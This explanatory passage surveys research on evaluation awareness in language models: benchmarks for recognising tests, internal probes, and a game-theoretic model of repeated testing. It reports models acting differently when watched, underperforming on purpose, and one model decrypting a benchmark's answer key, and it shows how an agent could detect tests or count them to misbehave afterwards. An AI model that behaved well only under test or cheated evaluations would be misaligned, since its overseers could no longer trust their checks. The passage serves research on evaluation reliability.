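A language model may infer from the text that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, the test is misleading even with perfect tools and fair tasks. The simulator assumption then fails because the agent's behaviour in simulation no longer matches its behaviour in use.

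*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a model could distort a test's results if it recognizes that it is being tested. It could behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It could also deliberately do worse to hide an ability, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

To measure how well models recognise tests, the researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use. They gave each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the record came from a test. The record's score is the share of the model's answers that are "test", so three out of five gives 0.6. The researchers summarise the results as an AUROC, the probability that a random test record scores higher than a random record of ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect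 recognition gives 1.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model in each commercial family did best. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools.

These scores depend on which questions researchers ask and which records they use. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked barely better than chance for another, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues choose them separately for each model. Every model also found conversations written by Claude models more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a benchmark that uses many Claude conversations as its examples of ordinary use will make tests look easier to recognise. The method also assumes that models answer honestly when asked whether they are being tested, and nobody has checked this assumption.

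Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2. "Metagaming" in the table means reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the answer.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% of runs in alignment tests |
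| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Suppose a model misbehaved only when it thought a conversation was real, and could tell tests from real conversations as accurately as the separate copy. It would take at least 98.9% of test runs for tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, so its rate of misbehaviour would be at least 86 times higher in real conversations than in tests (94.6% divided by 1.1%). This is an extreme case, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one unless asked.

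The tests were often recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the researchers continued real conversations instead, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

A model can also recognise a test without writing it down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the numbers that six open models compute internally. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one of which said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer ℓ of the model, they averaged the difference between the internal values a:

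v = average of [ a(real user) − a(AI evaluator) ]

They then measured how far the internal values for a new prompt point in the direction v. At the best layer, this measure separated test questions from real conversations in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no suggestion that the prompt might be a test, and the measure hardly predicted which answers did contain one. The test questions came from a benchmark and the real conversations from a chat service, so the measure may partly respond to style, and these results don't prove that the models identified the tests without saying so.

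### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning included the idea that they were being tested. The researchers changed this reasoning deliberately, so the result is more than a correlation. They had also trained models to avoid covert behaviour, and Heidari and colleagues point out that some of the improvement after training may come from the models recognising the test.

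Changing a model's internal values can have a similar effect. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that strengthening or weakening models' internal signs that they were being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal values so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This could help only testers with access to the model's internals, which black-box testing does not provide.

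Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), by contrast, inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on behaviour. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in one safety test. Heidari and colleagues, who review these studies, also cite models that scored as safer after training on documents about how tests work, even though they did not mention a test in their reasoning. The effect of test awareness seems to vary by model and task, and it cannot be ruled out just because a model does not mention a test in its reasoning.

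*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but states that they probably sometimes noticed without saying so. By contrast, one of Anthropic's models mentioned being tested so often that an outside organisation declined to assess its alignment because the results seemed unreliable.

Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 searched without finding the answer, then inferred that it was being tested, identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It tried this without success in 16 other cases.

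A reference solution helps with only some of these problems. If an agent deliberately fails a task, the reference shows that the task was possible, but not whether the agent lacked the ability or failed on purpose. If an agent behaves safely only because it recognises the test, it passes, and there is no failure to compare with the reference.

### Repeated tests that the agent cannot recognise

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model what testing could achieve if an agent could not recognise a test. In their model, the agent chooses between an action the tester considers good and one the tester considers bad. The tester may simulate this choice several times and deploys the agent only if it chooses the good action in every simulation.

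In one of their examples, a misaligned agent gains 10 points for a bad action after deployment and 1 for a good one. It gets nothing if it acts badly in a test. The tester runs a first test with probability 0.8 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 0.8. Every choice looks the same to the agent, so it has to use a single probability g of acting well:

chance of deployment = 0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²

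expected points = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The first term, 0.2, is the chance that the tester skips testing. An agent that always acts badly scores 2 points on average, and one that always acts well gets 1. The agent does best by acting well about 55% of the time, which gives 2.43 points.

The tests therefore screen out agents that sometimes act badly, because such an agent becomes less likely to pass every test as more are added. They also deter agents that would prefer to act badly, because any bad action might take place in a test.

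The second effect grows with the number of tests. If the tester always runs n of them, the agent expects gⁿ × (10 − 9g) points, and its best choice is:

g = 10n / (9(n + 1)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With two tests, the misaligned agent acts well 74% of the time. It has a 55% chance of passing both and then a 26% chance of acting badly, so the overall chance of a bad action after deployment is about 14%. With nine tests, g reaches 1 and the agent always acts well. The tests no longer reveal its preference, but it causes no harm as long as it cannot tell when the tests are over. If the bad action were worth 100 points instead of 10, g would reach 1 with 99 tests.

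Tewolde and colleagues also consider several kinds of situation, such as driving in a city and on a motorway. An agent may then behave well in one kind to improve its chance of being deployed, and badly in another.

The model assumes that the agent cannot distinguish a test from reality and does not remember whether it has already been tested. An agent that can recognise tests acts well in all of them and badly afterwards, so it gets the full 10 points however many tests there are. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. GPT-5.2 can identify nearly every traditional test, which suggests that the first assumption often fails for current language models.

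The assumption about memory is easier to satisfy for a model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could count the tests it has passed. If it also knew that the tester always runs nine tests, it could behave well in all nine and badly in the tenth situation, even if that situation looked exactly like the tests.
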